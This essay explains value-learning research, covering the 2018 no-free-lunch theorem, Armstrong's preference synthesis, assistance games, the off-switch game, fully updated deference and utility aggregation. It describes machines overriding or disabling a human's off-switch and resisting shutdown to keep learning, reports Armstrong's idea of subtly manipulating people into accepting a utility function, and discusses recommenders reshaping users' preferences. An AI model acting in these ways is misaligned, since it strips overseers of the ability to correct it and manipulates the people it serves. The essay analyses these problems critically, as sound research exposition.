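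The assumption that she is noisily rational only accounts for occasional, random mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated mistakes bias the inference. If she forgets the ticket every month, the model will treat forgetting as a preference.

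How much this matters depends on what the system is for. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn someone's goal in a limited task, such as which route she likes to take to work. If the system gets the route slightly wrong, she loses a few minutes and can ignore its advice next time. Errors matter more in ambitious value learning, which is meant for far more capable systems. Such a system would reach outcomes that she has never experienced and could not have brought about herself, so her past behaviour gives little direct evidence about how she would value them.

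### The 2018 theorem

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both a person's mistakes and her goals. The obvious plan for ambitious value learning depends on inferring both, so that the AI can discard the mistakes and pursue the goals.

In the easiest version of the task, the observer knows exactly how the environment works and knows the person's entire *policy*, $\pi$, which specifies what she would do in every situation, including those she has never been in. The observer can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It has to split the policy into a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into the behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

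The theorem states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$, so the person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. It also rules out very few planners, because it excludes only those that can't produce $\pi$ from any reward function.

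Consider someone who always takes cake when she could have salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | She takes | A helpful machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Cake | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Cake | Salad |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake from fixed habit | Cake | Either |

Offering her more dishes doesn't help distinguish these explanations. If she loves salad but always does the opposite of what would satisfy her, her reward and her planner are both reversed, and the reversals cancel at every meal. If she acts from fixed habit, she has a habit for every menu. The table also leaves out the explanation many people would find most plausible, that she gives in to temptation, as the man with the Doritos may do.

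A cautious policy can't guarantee low regret either. The machine's *regret* is the difference between the reward it could have obtained for her and the reward it actually obtains. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half the worst possible regret. With two dishes, the worst possible regret is 2, from serving a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Always serving cake risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other policy can reduce it further.

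Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. In their case, the person's behaviour is the "is", her reward function is the "ought", and the further premise is an assumption about her planner.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The hypothesis that a woman loves salad and perfectly sabotages herself seems absurd. Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might expect this rule to exclude the absurd pairs of planner and reward too.

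Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Any pair that explains the person's behaviour already contains that behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs contain almost nothing else:

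- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that follows the policy regardless;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the same reward and planner, with both of their signs reversed.

A programmer who had the policy could write any of these in a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour.

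A similar argument applies to opposite goals. Suppose we had the most sensible possible account of the swimmer, with all her real goals and weaknesses. We could reverse every reward in it and have the planner reverse them back before it starts. The new program would be about as long as the old one, so simplicity gives no good reason to prefer her goals to their exact opposite.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argued that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to state how far each decision departs from what the person really wanted. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of their behaviour would contain only the distorted bids, so the sensible account has to add the undistorted ones.

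People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's puzzle and then argued with them, some changed their minds. An account of someone's goals therefore partly depends on who wrote it and when.

Suppose an absurd pair takes 100 more bits to write down than the policy, and the sensible pair takes 10,000 more. The standard way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the absurd pair would start out $2^{9900}$ times as probable as the sensible one. No evidence could reduce this ratio, because both pairs fit the behaviour perfectly.

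These figures are invented, and the claim that the sensible account is much longer is a conjecture that Mindermann and Armstrong argue for but do not prove. Complexity also depends on the programming language, so they had to assume a reasonable one, in which simple operations have short programs. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself because a machine that cannot distinguish the swimmer's goals from their opposites should not maximise either.

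### Adding assumptions

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. The theorem applies to people too, so they must be using more than observation and simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call what people add *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and nobody can learn them from behaviour alone.

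Readers of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* discussed where people's assumptions might come from. One asked whether someone who pursues profit differs in any relevant way from someone who pursues losses but does everything backwards. Someone replied that people start with a strong belief that others are pursuing things they want. Another reader suggested that people simulate each other using similar brains, which would explain why they find it harder to read very different minds. An AI would not have this advantage unless somebody built it in.

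The most direct option is for designers to tell the system what mistakes to expect from people. For example, if they specify that a person discounts the future too steeply, the system can infer what she wanted from her procrastination. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier work found that modelling people's irrationality explicitly can make inferences about their rewards more accurate than assuming they are rational. But any specification short enough to write down will be wrong about real people in some respects, and a system with a wrong model can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

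It may be possible to learn a person's mistakes from tasks where everyone knows the goal. If the swimmer plays a route-finding game in which the shortest route wins, every detour is a mistake, and the system can learn what kind of detours she makes. It can then use this model of her planner to interpret choices where her goal is unknown. In the notation of the theorem, the game shows what $p$ does with some rewards, and the system has to assume that $p$ works similarly with others. This assumption seems reasonable for related tasks, but it is much less clear that someone who misjudges distances in a game misjudges her own need for a clinic in the same way.

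Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour. The theorem covers it too, and a perfectly contrary person would also say the opposite of what she meant. To use her answers, designers have to assume some connection between what people say and what they want. They might assume that her words and actions should mostly agree, or that people lie about their values in much the same way as they lie about facts. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* also mentions a proposal to ask people how they would like to live while they work out their values, and then to learn from the lives they go on to lead. This gives their answers to that one question more weight than anything else they say or do. But a person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions, and people who say they want to be free from manipulation may be wrong about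 what would serve them best.

A city could also limit itself to narrow goals. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The theorem still applies, since the same trips are consistent with travellers wanting not to arrive. This ambiguity does no harm here because the assumption that people usually want to arrive is close enough to true, and because the system only recommends routes. A city could learn bus routes this way, but it would still need to decide how much to spend on buses.

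Another way to limit the damage is to use a *quantilizer*, which ranks the available actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 5 per cent, rather than always taking the highest-ranked. This makes it less likely to choose an extreme action that scores well only because the learned function is wrong. Uncertainty about the function does not solve the problem on its own, because a machine that had learned all it could from behaviour would still maximise the average of the functions it had not ruled out.

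### What experiments can add

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an observer's assumptions limit what it can infer about someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best available behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action she prefers in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the others. This would be of little use in setting a budget, which requires weighing a slightly worse pool against a much better clinic. If the observer assumes that she is noisily rational, it can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she encounters each situation. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this assumption is unrealistic, because a person would have to know the value of every option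 perfectly to be noisily rational in exactly this way.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an observer can tell a biased person from an unbiased one. In their model, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success and updates her beliefs correctly on what she perceives. If she is biased, she sometimes misperceives the result. Say she recognises a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then seems to her to succeed with probability

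$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose the swimmer has a good swim 80 per cent of the time at one pool and 60 per cent at another, but notices only half of her good swims and never mistakes a bad one for a good one. She seems to herself to have good swims 40 and 30 per cent of the time. Now suppose a second, unbiased swimmer starts with the same beliefs and really does have good swims only 40 and 30 per cent of the time. Both would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the swimmers apart, however long it watches. In simulations, statistical classifiers that tried were right 50 per cent of the time.

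Experiments can help with a different bias. Someone with *confirmation bias* tends to discount bad results from options she already thinks well of. Biechy and colleagues let the observer make her chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, but a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds of forced failures reliably separated the two types. The test can fail for the swimmer who overlooks half her good swims, because she recognises a bad swim as readily as anyone else.

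These experiments do not contradict the 2018 theorem. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how she would react to 16 failures in a row. Biechy and colleagues can reach an answer because they consider only two possible planners and assume they know how each one works. They have not tested the method on people, and they warn that so many failures would frustrate real users or drive them away. They also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, which would rule out a city secretly making residents' swims worse to find out whether they are biased in favour of the pool.

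### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong responded to the theorem by looking inside the person's head instead of relying on behaviour. In June 2019 he published a research agenda for combining the preferences one person holds at a given time into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, but people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

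The process starts with *partial preferences*. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich" or "I don't want to walk down that alley", she compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect and finds one better. Armstrong defines her preferences as these comparisons in her mental models. He acknowledges that this is a normative assumption and that preferences could be defined differently. But it avoids the theorem, because two people who behave identically can have different mental models.

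The AI then has to find these comparisons, including many that the person has never consciously made. Armstrong suggests asking her short hypothetical questions, because a long story or argument might create the preferences it was supposed to uncover. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he expects the answers to contradict each other more than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random. The AI must also work out what the words in her head refer to. It could, for example, check which features of the world change along with her idea of being rich.

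Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the swimmer has not considered. It weights each group by how strongly she feels, giving less weight to preferences about bizarre situations, and adds up the weighted preferences. If her attachment to her morning routine favours the pool with weight 5, and her concern for sick neighbours favours the clinic with weight 4, the pool scores higher by 1.

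*Meta-preferences* (preferences about her preferences) can change this. If she wishes she were less attached to her routine, the AI might reduce its weight from 5 to 3, and the clinic would then win by 1. She may also have views about the synthesis itself, such as wanting her values to be simple, and these can affect how the AI combines her preferences. Finally, the designers check whether the result looks disastrous by standards the process may have missed.

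Armstrong chose a utility function as the end product because it would remain stable when a system modified itself, and because he expected people's values to become fixed in the near future anyway. His choice did not depend on people already having a utility function. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied the procedure to a simple artificial agent with contradictory preferences and found that there might be a cleaner way to combine them. He also tried ranking the *Star Wars* films, and took this as evidence that people construct their preferences as they go and that the process has no single clear outcome.

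One reader of the agenda doubted that machine learning could extend partial preferences to new situations. He valued conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and he thought working this out would take philosophy. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning could not do this, and said the difficulty lay in the step that connects words with the world.

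Armstrong had argued that the result would be safe, since an intelligent AI would avoid any outcome that people could easily recognise as a failure, such as ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain. The same reader replied that if a separate procedure produces the utility function, the AI's intelligence cannot correct that procedure's mistakes. Armstrong answered that the AI would use its intelligence to approximate the ideal procedure. This helps only if the ideal procedure is good, and most of the agenda is an attempt to show that it would be.

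Armstrong expected most people to reject the utility function when the AI showed it to them, because they dislike having a machine tell them what they want. He suggested involving them in constructing it, and added that if the function seemed safe, it might be right for the AI to manipulate people subtly towards accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The problem is worse for the swimmer, because if the system has shaped her agreement, her agreement is no longer evidence that it inferred her utility function correctly.

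Armstrong gave the whole approach a little over a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas useful elsewhere.

### Inferring values from other values

Most outcomes that matter to people never come up in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalisation problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can fill some gaps, as when Spotify uses what similar listeners enjoy to predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like. But they are unreliable for outcomes without precedents, such as new kinds of catastrophe, and a more powerful system will be able to cause more such outcomes.

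De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are more predictable than they look because people want many things as means to other things they want. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values their health. A system can likewise infer that a woman values being vaccinated from her desire to avoid flu and her belief that vaccination prevents it.

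In his model, the value of an outcome is whatever value it has in itself, plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about. Say catching flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination cuts her chance of flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If vaccination has no value in itself, its value to her is

$$(0.04 \times -100) - (0.10 \times -100) = 6$$

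A utility function could record the 6 and the −100, but not that she values one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is why researchers have overlooked the structure. A system that watched her get vaccinated and assigned a reward to being vaccinated would miss her reason for doing it. If a better drug made the vaccine unnecessary, the system might keep arranging injections for her.

This is a good account of how to extend what a system already knows about someone's values, but it does less to show how the system could learn the first few. The inference assumes that people want whatever they believe will get them what they want, which is an assumption about their planner. If the system started with the signs of a person's basic values reversed, it would also reverse every value it derived from them, and the results would be just as consistent. The method also carries the person's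 false beliefs into the values it infers. De Font-Reaulx asks, without answering, whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

### Hidden values or none

The 2018 theorem assumes that a person has a reward function and shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal which one. It does not show that people lack true utility functions. But it would be just as hard to prove from behaviour that a person has one at all, because every possible policy fits some planner and reward, including the policy of a thermostat or of someone who acts purely from habit.

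Some people's preferences may really be incomplete, for reasons unrelated to the theorem. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when options are incommensurable, there is no preference to infer from the data. The pool and the clinic may be incommensurable for the swimmer.

One of Armstrong's readers argued, more radically, that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some model of her. Once designers have chosen a model and a method, he concluded, there are no further "actual" preferences against which the AI could check its answer. Armstrong replied that this was partly why he wrote of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. In his view, designers should ask whether the function is adequate, not whether it is true.

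In practice, a system faces the same problem whether the swimmer's utility function is hidden or does not exist. It can always produce a function, but the result depends partly on assumptions that her behaviour cannot test. Suppose it closes the pool because it has classified her morning swim as a habit, but she says she loves swimming. Ten more years of turnstile records would not show whether the classification was correct.

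## Assistance games: a machine unsure of what people want

Most of the methods in the previous section learn a person's utility function first and act on it afterwards. Stuart Russell has proposed machines that stay uncertain about the function and keep learning about it while they act. He set out three principles for them in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

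- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
- At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The first principle gives the machine no interests of its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell contrasted it with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which tells a robot to preserve itself. He thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine that only serves people's preferences will protect itself whenever they would be worse off without it.

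The second principle matters only while the machine can still learn more about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask, watch and wait. After that, it would just maximise an average of the remaining possible goals.

### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game for a human and a robot, now known as an assistance game. It begins with a random draw of the human's goal, $\theta$, from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the result. In each round both players observe the state of the world, $s$, and choose actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$. Both then receive the same reward,

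$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

and the world moves to a new state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The robot does not take over the human's desires. If she wants coffee, its goal is for her to have coffee, and it has no use for coffee itself.

Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, then working alone she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences would conclude from this that she probably prefers paperclips by a wide margin, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up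 0.04, but the robot can learn that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

This works only if the robot knows that she is teaching. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if her goal had been different.

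Finding good policies can also be hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human sees something about the world that the assistant can only infer from her actions. The paper gives algorithms that approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the value that the best pair of policies would have achieved, and proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. So a human and a machine may fall well short of the best they could achieve together, even if they have exactly the same goal.

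The basic game assumes that the human has a single, fixed reward function and knows what it is. In the swimmer's case, this takes the existence claim for granted. Russell mentions versions for people who make mistakes or do not know their own preferences, but these still assume that each person has a function for the machine to find.

### The off-switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the goal would remove this reason. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing any human control. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

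Suppose the swimmer is the city's only resident, and the system is considering closing the pool to pay for the clinic. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the closure is worth +10 to her, and otherwise it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the system asks first, and she always allows a good closure and vetoes a bad one, the expected value is

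$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The system should therefore ask. If she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth slightly less, but it is still much better than acting at once:

$$0.6 \times 0.95 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 5.5$$

Suppose the system has studied her for several more years and is 99 per cent sure the closure would be good for her.

| System's confidence | Her error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
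|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 5% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the system closes the pool without asking. Her veto would still prevent most bad closures, but bad closures are now so rare that she would block good ones far more often. If the system's confidence is $p$ and her error rate is $e$, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and asking is worth $10(p-e)$. For any $p$ above one half, asking is better only when the system is more likely than she is to be wrong ($1-p > e$). If her error rate is 5 per cent, the system stops asking once it is more than 95 per cent confident.

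Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version. If the human is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the machine is certain of the action's value, asking is optimal only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with a human of limited rationality, a machine will not disable its off switch only if it is uncertain.

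They also considered a noisily rational human and a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of asking is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as its true value $U$ rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and her good judgement. The second term is the machine's expected loss if she pressed the switch at random.

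Overriding the swimmer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which should not give the child an off-switch. If the system's 99 per cent is accurate, the swimmer also does better on average when it ignores her. But in this model she has a veto only because her decision gives the machine information, so the veto loses its value as the machine gets better at inferring what she wants. An elected council, by contrast, keeps its right to reject a budget even when its staff become good at predicting its votes.

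Designers could try to keep the machine uncertain for longer than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for a city budget.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of the off-switch game, which is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the action. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide. In the example, suppose the system is only 60 per cent confident that the closure would be good, but could find out for certain by studying the swimmer for another month. Disabling the switch, finding out and acting only if the closure is good would be worth 6, compared with 5.5 for letting her decide, so the system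 would override her despite being very unsure.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty to keep a machine correctable. Suppose a machine gives equal probability to three possible goals. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers moving to shut it down, and concludes that the goal must be the second or the third. Measured by the correct goal, the machine would score 100 if it knew which of the two was right and 50 if it compromised between them, while people left to themselves would score 70. Shutting down then looks better than compromising. But the machine could also refuse to shut down, observe people until it knows the right goal, and score close to 100. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist from the start.

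Whether this resistance is bad depends on which goal the machine infers. If it infers people's real goal, its resistance gives them 100 instead of 70. If its initial assumptions rule out their real goal, it will learn everything it can, settle on a wrong one and resist just as firmly. Suppose the city's system considers many theories about how residents value swimming, health and travel, but none in which they value making their own decisions. It can then treat the swimmer's protest only as evidence about swimming. It might reopen the pool, but it would not consider giving the council back its vote.

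Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that the objection describes a machine certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the designers had excluded the true goal but included one close enough that maximising it gave people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, people would probably still do far better than they could on their own. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action, so the machine should announce it and let people veto it, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

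Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people can currently state would settle far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people could trust to act alone, but it would still not let them shut it down or edit the rule. He granted that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. Russell had compared writing such a rule to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

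They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. Engineers train current systems by rewarding good results, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to specify a goal about the outside world in these systems, let alone a set of possible goals. Russell thought future systems might combine this kind of training with parts that people can program directly.

Yudkowsky's narrower claim seems right. People most need an off-switch when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and uncertainty within the designers' assumptions cannot protect against a mistake in those assumptions. Such mistakes are plausible because behaviour alone cannot identify a person's reward function, so what the machine infers depends heavily on those assumptions. In his 99.9 per cent reply, Russell assumes that a nearly correct goal produces a nearly ideal outcome, which is part of what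 he and Yudkowsky disagree about. His argument is more convincing for machines that are still learning quickly and have limited power, because they would benefit most from asking and could achieve least by resisting.

### Several people, several rewards

A real city has many residents, and Russell's first principle gives no method for weighing their preferences against each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls this the open problem most relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences. He lists difficulties including people with evil preferences, goods that people value because others have less of them, and the comparison of preferences between people, but offers no rule for any of them.

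Technical work has had to choose a rule anyway. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, extends the game to one robot and $N$ humans. In its main example, the robot maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, after scaling them so that each person's rewards across all the options add up to 1. This scaling is an interpersonal comparison. If the swimmer cares only about the pool, she gives it 1. Two neighbours who care equally about the library and the clinic, and not about the pool, each give those two projects 0.5. All three projects tie at 1, because the scaling lets the swimmer put as much weight on her one project as both neighbours together put on either of theirs.

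The robot also needs more information when it serves several people than when it serves one. With one slightly unreliable person, it can choose whatever she suggests most often. With several, the best choice may be nobody's favourite, as when the library beat both the pool and the car park for the swimmer and her neighbour, and the robot could not discover that by counting first choices.

The players' interests now conflict as well. The robot maximises the total, while each human wants the outcome that is best for her, so she may gain by misrepresenting her preferences. Suppose the system sets the pool's weekly hours at the average of what three residents' behaviour suggests they want. The swimmer wants 40 hours and the other two want 10 each. If she behaves honestly, the pool opens for 20 hours. To get 40, she has to behave as if she wanted

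$$3 \times 40 - (10 + 10) = 100$$

The same formula works against a standard inverse reinforcement learning method that Fickinger and colleagues tested, which matches the robot's behaviour to the average of the demonstrations. A computer can quickly find the most advantageous false demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. In a small grid world with two humans, the second did best by being honest when the first wanted something compatible with her own goal, but did better by exaggerating when the first wanted something different.

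A better learning method would not remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about procedures in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If such a procedure involves no chance, it either allows only two possible outcomes or lets one person choose. Procedures that use chance can only mix arrangements of roughly these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues showed that the theorem applies to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations, if people care much more about what the robot will do than about the demonstrations.

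A follow-up with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives a real example of people exploiting a system that learned from them. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Within 24 hours a group of pranksters, who lost nothing by sending extreme messages, had trained it to make racist comments.

The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. Pretending to want 100 hours of swimming is much less attractive if the swimmer has to spend 100 hours a week in the water. Let $\beta$ be the weight a person gives to the direct results of her demonstration, compared with the results of the robot's later actions. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$, nobody gains from misleading the robot when $\beta$ is greater than $M$. Smaller values also help. When three people vote on three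 options, a third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation if voting has no direct consequences, but only a ninth are if $\beta$ is 1.

This condition is hard to meet. If rewards go up to 10, what people do for themselves has to matter to them more than ten times as much as what the robot does. That may be true when a machine helps a team with a small part of its work, but it is unlikely when a machine sets a city's whole budget. In that case, a few extra bus journeys might save a route for years, and answering a survey takes even less effort.

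### Preferences the machine can change

In the standard assistance game the human's goal stays fixed, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still uses a single goal for the whole game. But people's actual preferences change, partly in response to machines. Russell's example is software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is clicks, it can learn to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict.

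*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. In the model, a person's state of mind at time $t$, $\theta_t$, determines how she evaluates events, and the machine's actions can change that state. The same event can therefore have different values depending on her state of mind when she evaluates it.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob values being shown them at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once they have influenced him. The original Bob would never want to see the theories, even if he came to believe them, while the influenced Bob would always want to. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best by both Bobs' standards.

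A machine might add up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, as many recommendation systems in effect do. If leaving him alone is worth 0, ten rounds of conspiracy theories score

$$-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$$

so the machine turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two rounds it would gain nothing by doing this, but shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people. The machine could instead use the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he already believes the theories, the machine will keep feeding them to him. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

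The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a man who is afraid of water and hates his first swimming lesson, then comes to love swimming. Many people would want the machine to encourage that man, even if they think the natural Bob is the real one. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a case may not determine which preferences should count, so somebody has to make that judgement.

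They compared eight possible objectives for the machine. Each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the machine so cautious that it would often do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

A city cannot choose to do nothing, however, because every budget influences what its residents will want. If the system closes the pool, some children will never learn to swim, and in twenty years few adults may miss it. A system that scores budgets by residents' future satisfaction can count this indifference in favour of the closure, even though the closure caused it.

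## Adding everyone's utilities into one function

Russell left open how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's. A common answer is to score every outcome for each person and add up the scores. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) turned this answer into a design for a machine that would act for everyone.

The design has two stages. In the first, a system watches people and builds a model of their society, but takes no actions in the world. Each person talks to a separate assistant, and the assistants do not communicate with each other, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. In the second stage, another system uses the finished model to decide what to do. It shows each possible future to a simulated version of each person, who looks around in it and rates it from 0 to 1. Simulated parents answer for young children.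 The system then chooses the actions with the highest expected average rating,

$$W(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(h)$$

where $h$ is a future and $u_i(h)$ is person $i$'s rating of it. In the city, a simulated swimmer would rate next year with and without the pool, and the real one would not have to be asked.

The simulated people rate even a distant future by today's values. If they used the values people will hold by then, the system could raise its score by altering people, even through brain surgery. Hibbard also wanted the system to relearn people's values regularly, since nobody today would want machines to enforce the prejudices of past centuries. But each update would also include changes the system itself had caused, such as people losing interest in swimming after the pool closed.

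How the system counts the dead also affects the average. Suppose three people rate their prospects at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the system dropped people from the average when they died, the third person's death would raise it to 0.85. Hibbard therefore kept the dead in the average with a rating of 0.

He admitted that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values", because the ratings are subjective. He added them anyway because he thought that a machine unable to combine people's values could serve only one person, and that a powerful machine would make that person a dictator. He compared the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", and expected averaging to reduce the effect of inconsistencies in people's ratings. But a council can also avoid a dictator by voting, which combines its members' views without giving anyone a utility function.

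Maximising an average can also leave a few people very badly off if enough others gain. Hibbard considered maximising the lowest rating instead, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. But if one person rated every future at 0, the lowest rating would always be 0, and the machine couldn't use the rule to choose between futures. He settled on a compromise that averages $f(u_i)$ rather than $u_i$, where $f$ rises more slowly as ratings get higher. If $f$ is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to their score, while raising someone from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03.

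### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi had published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions:

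$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c$$

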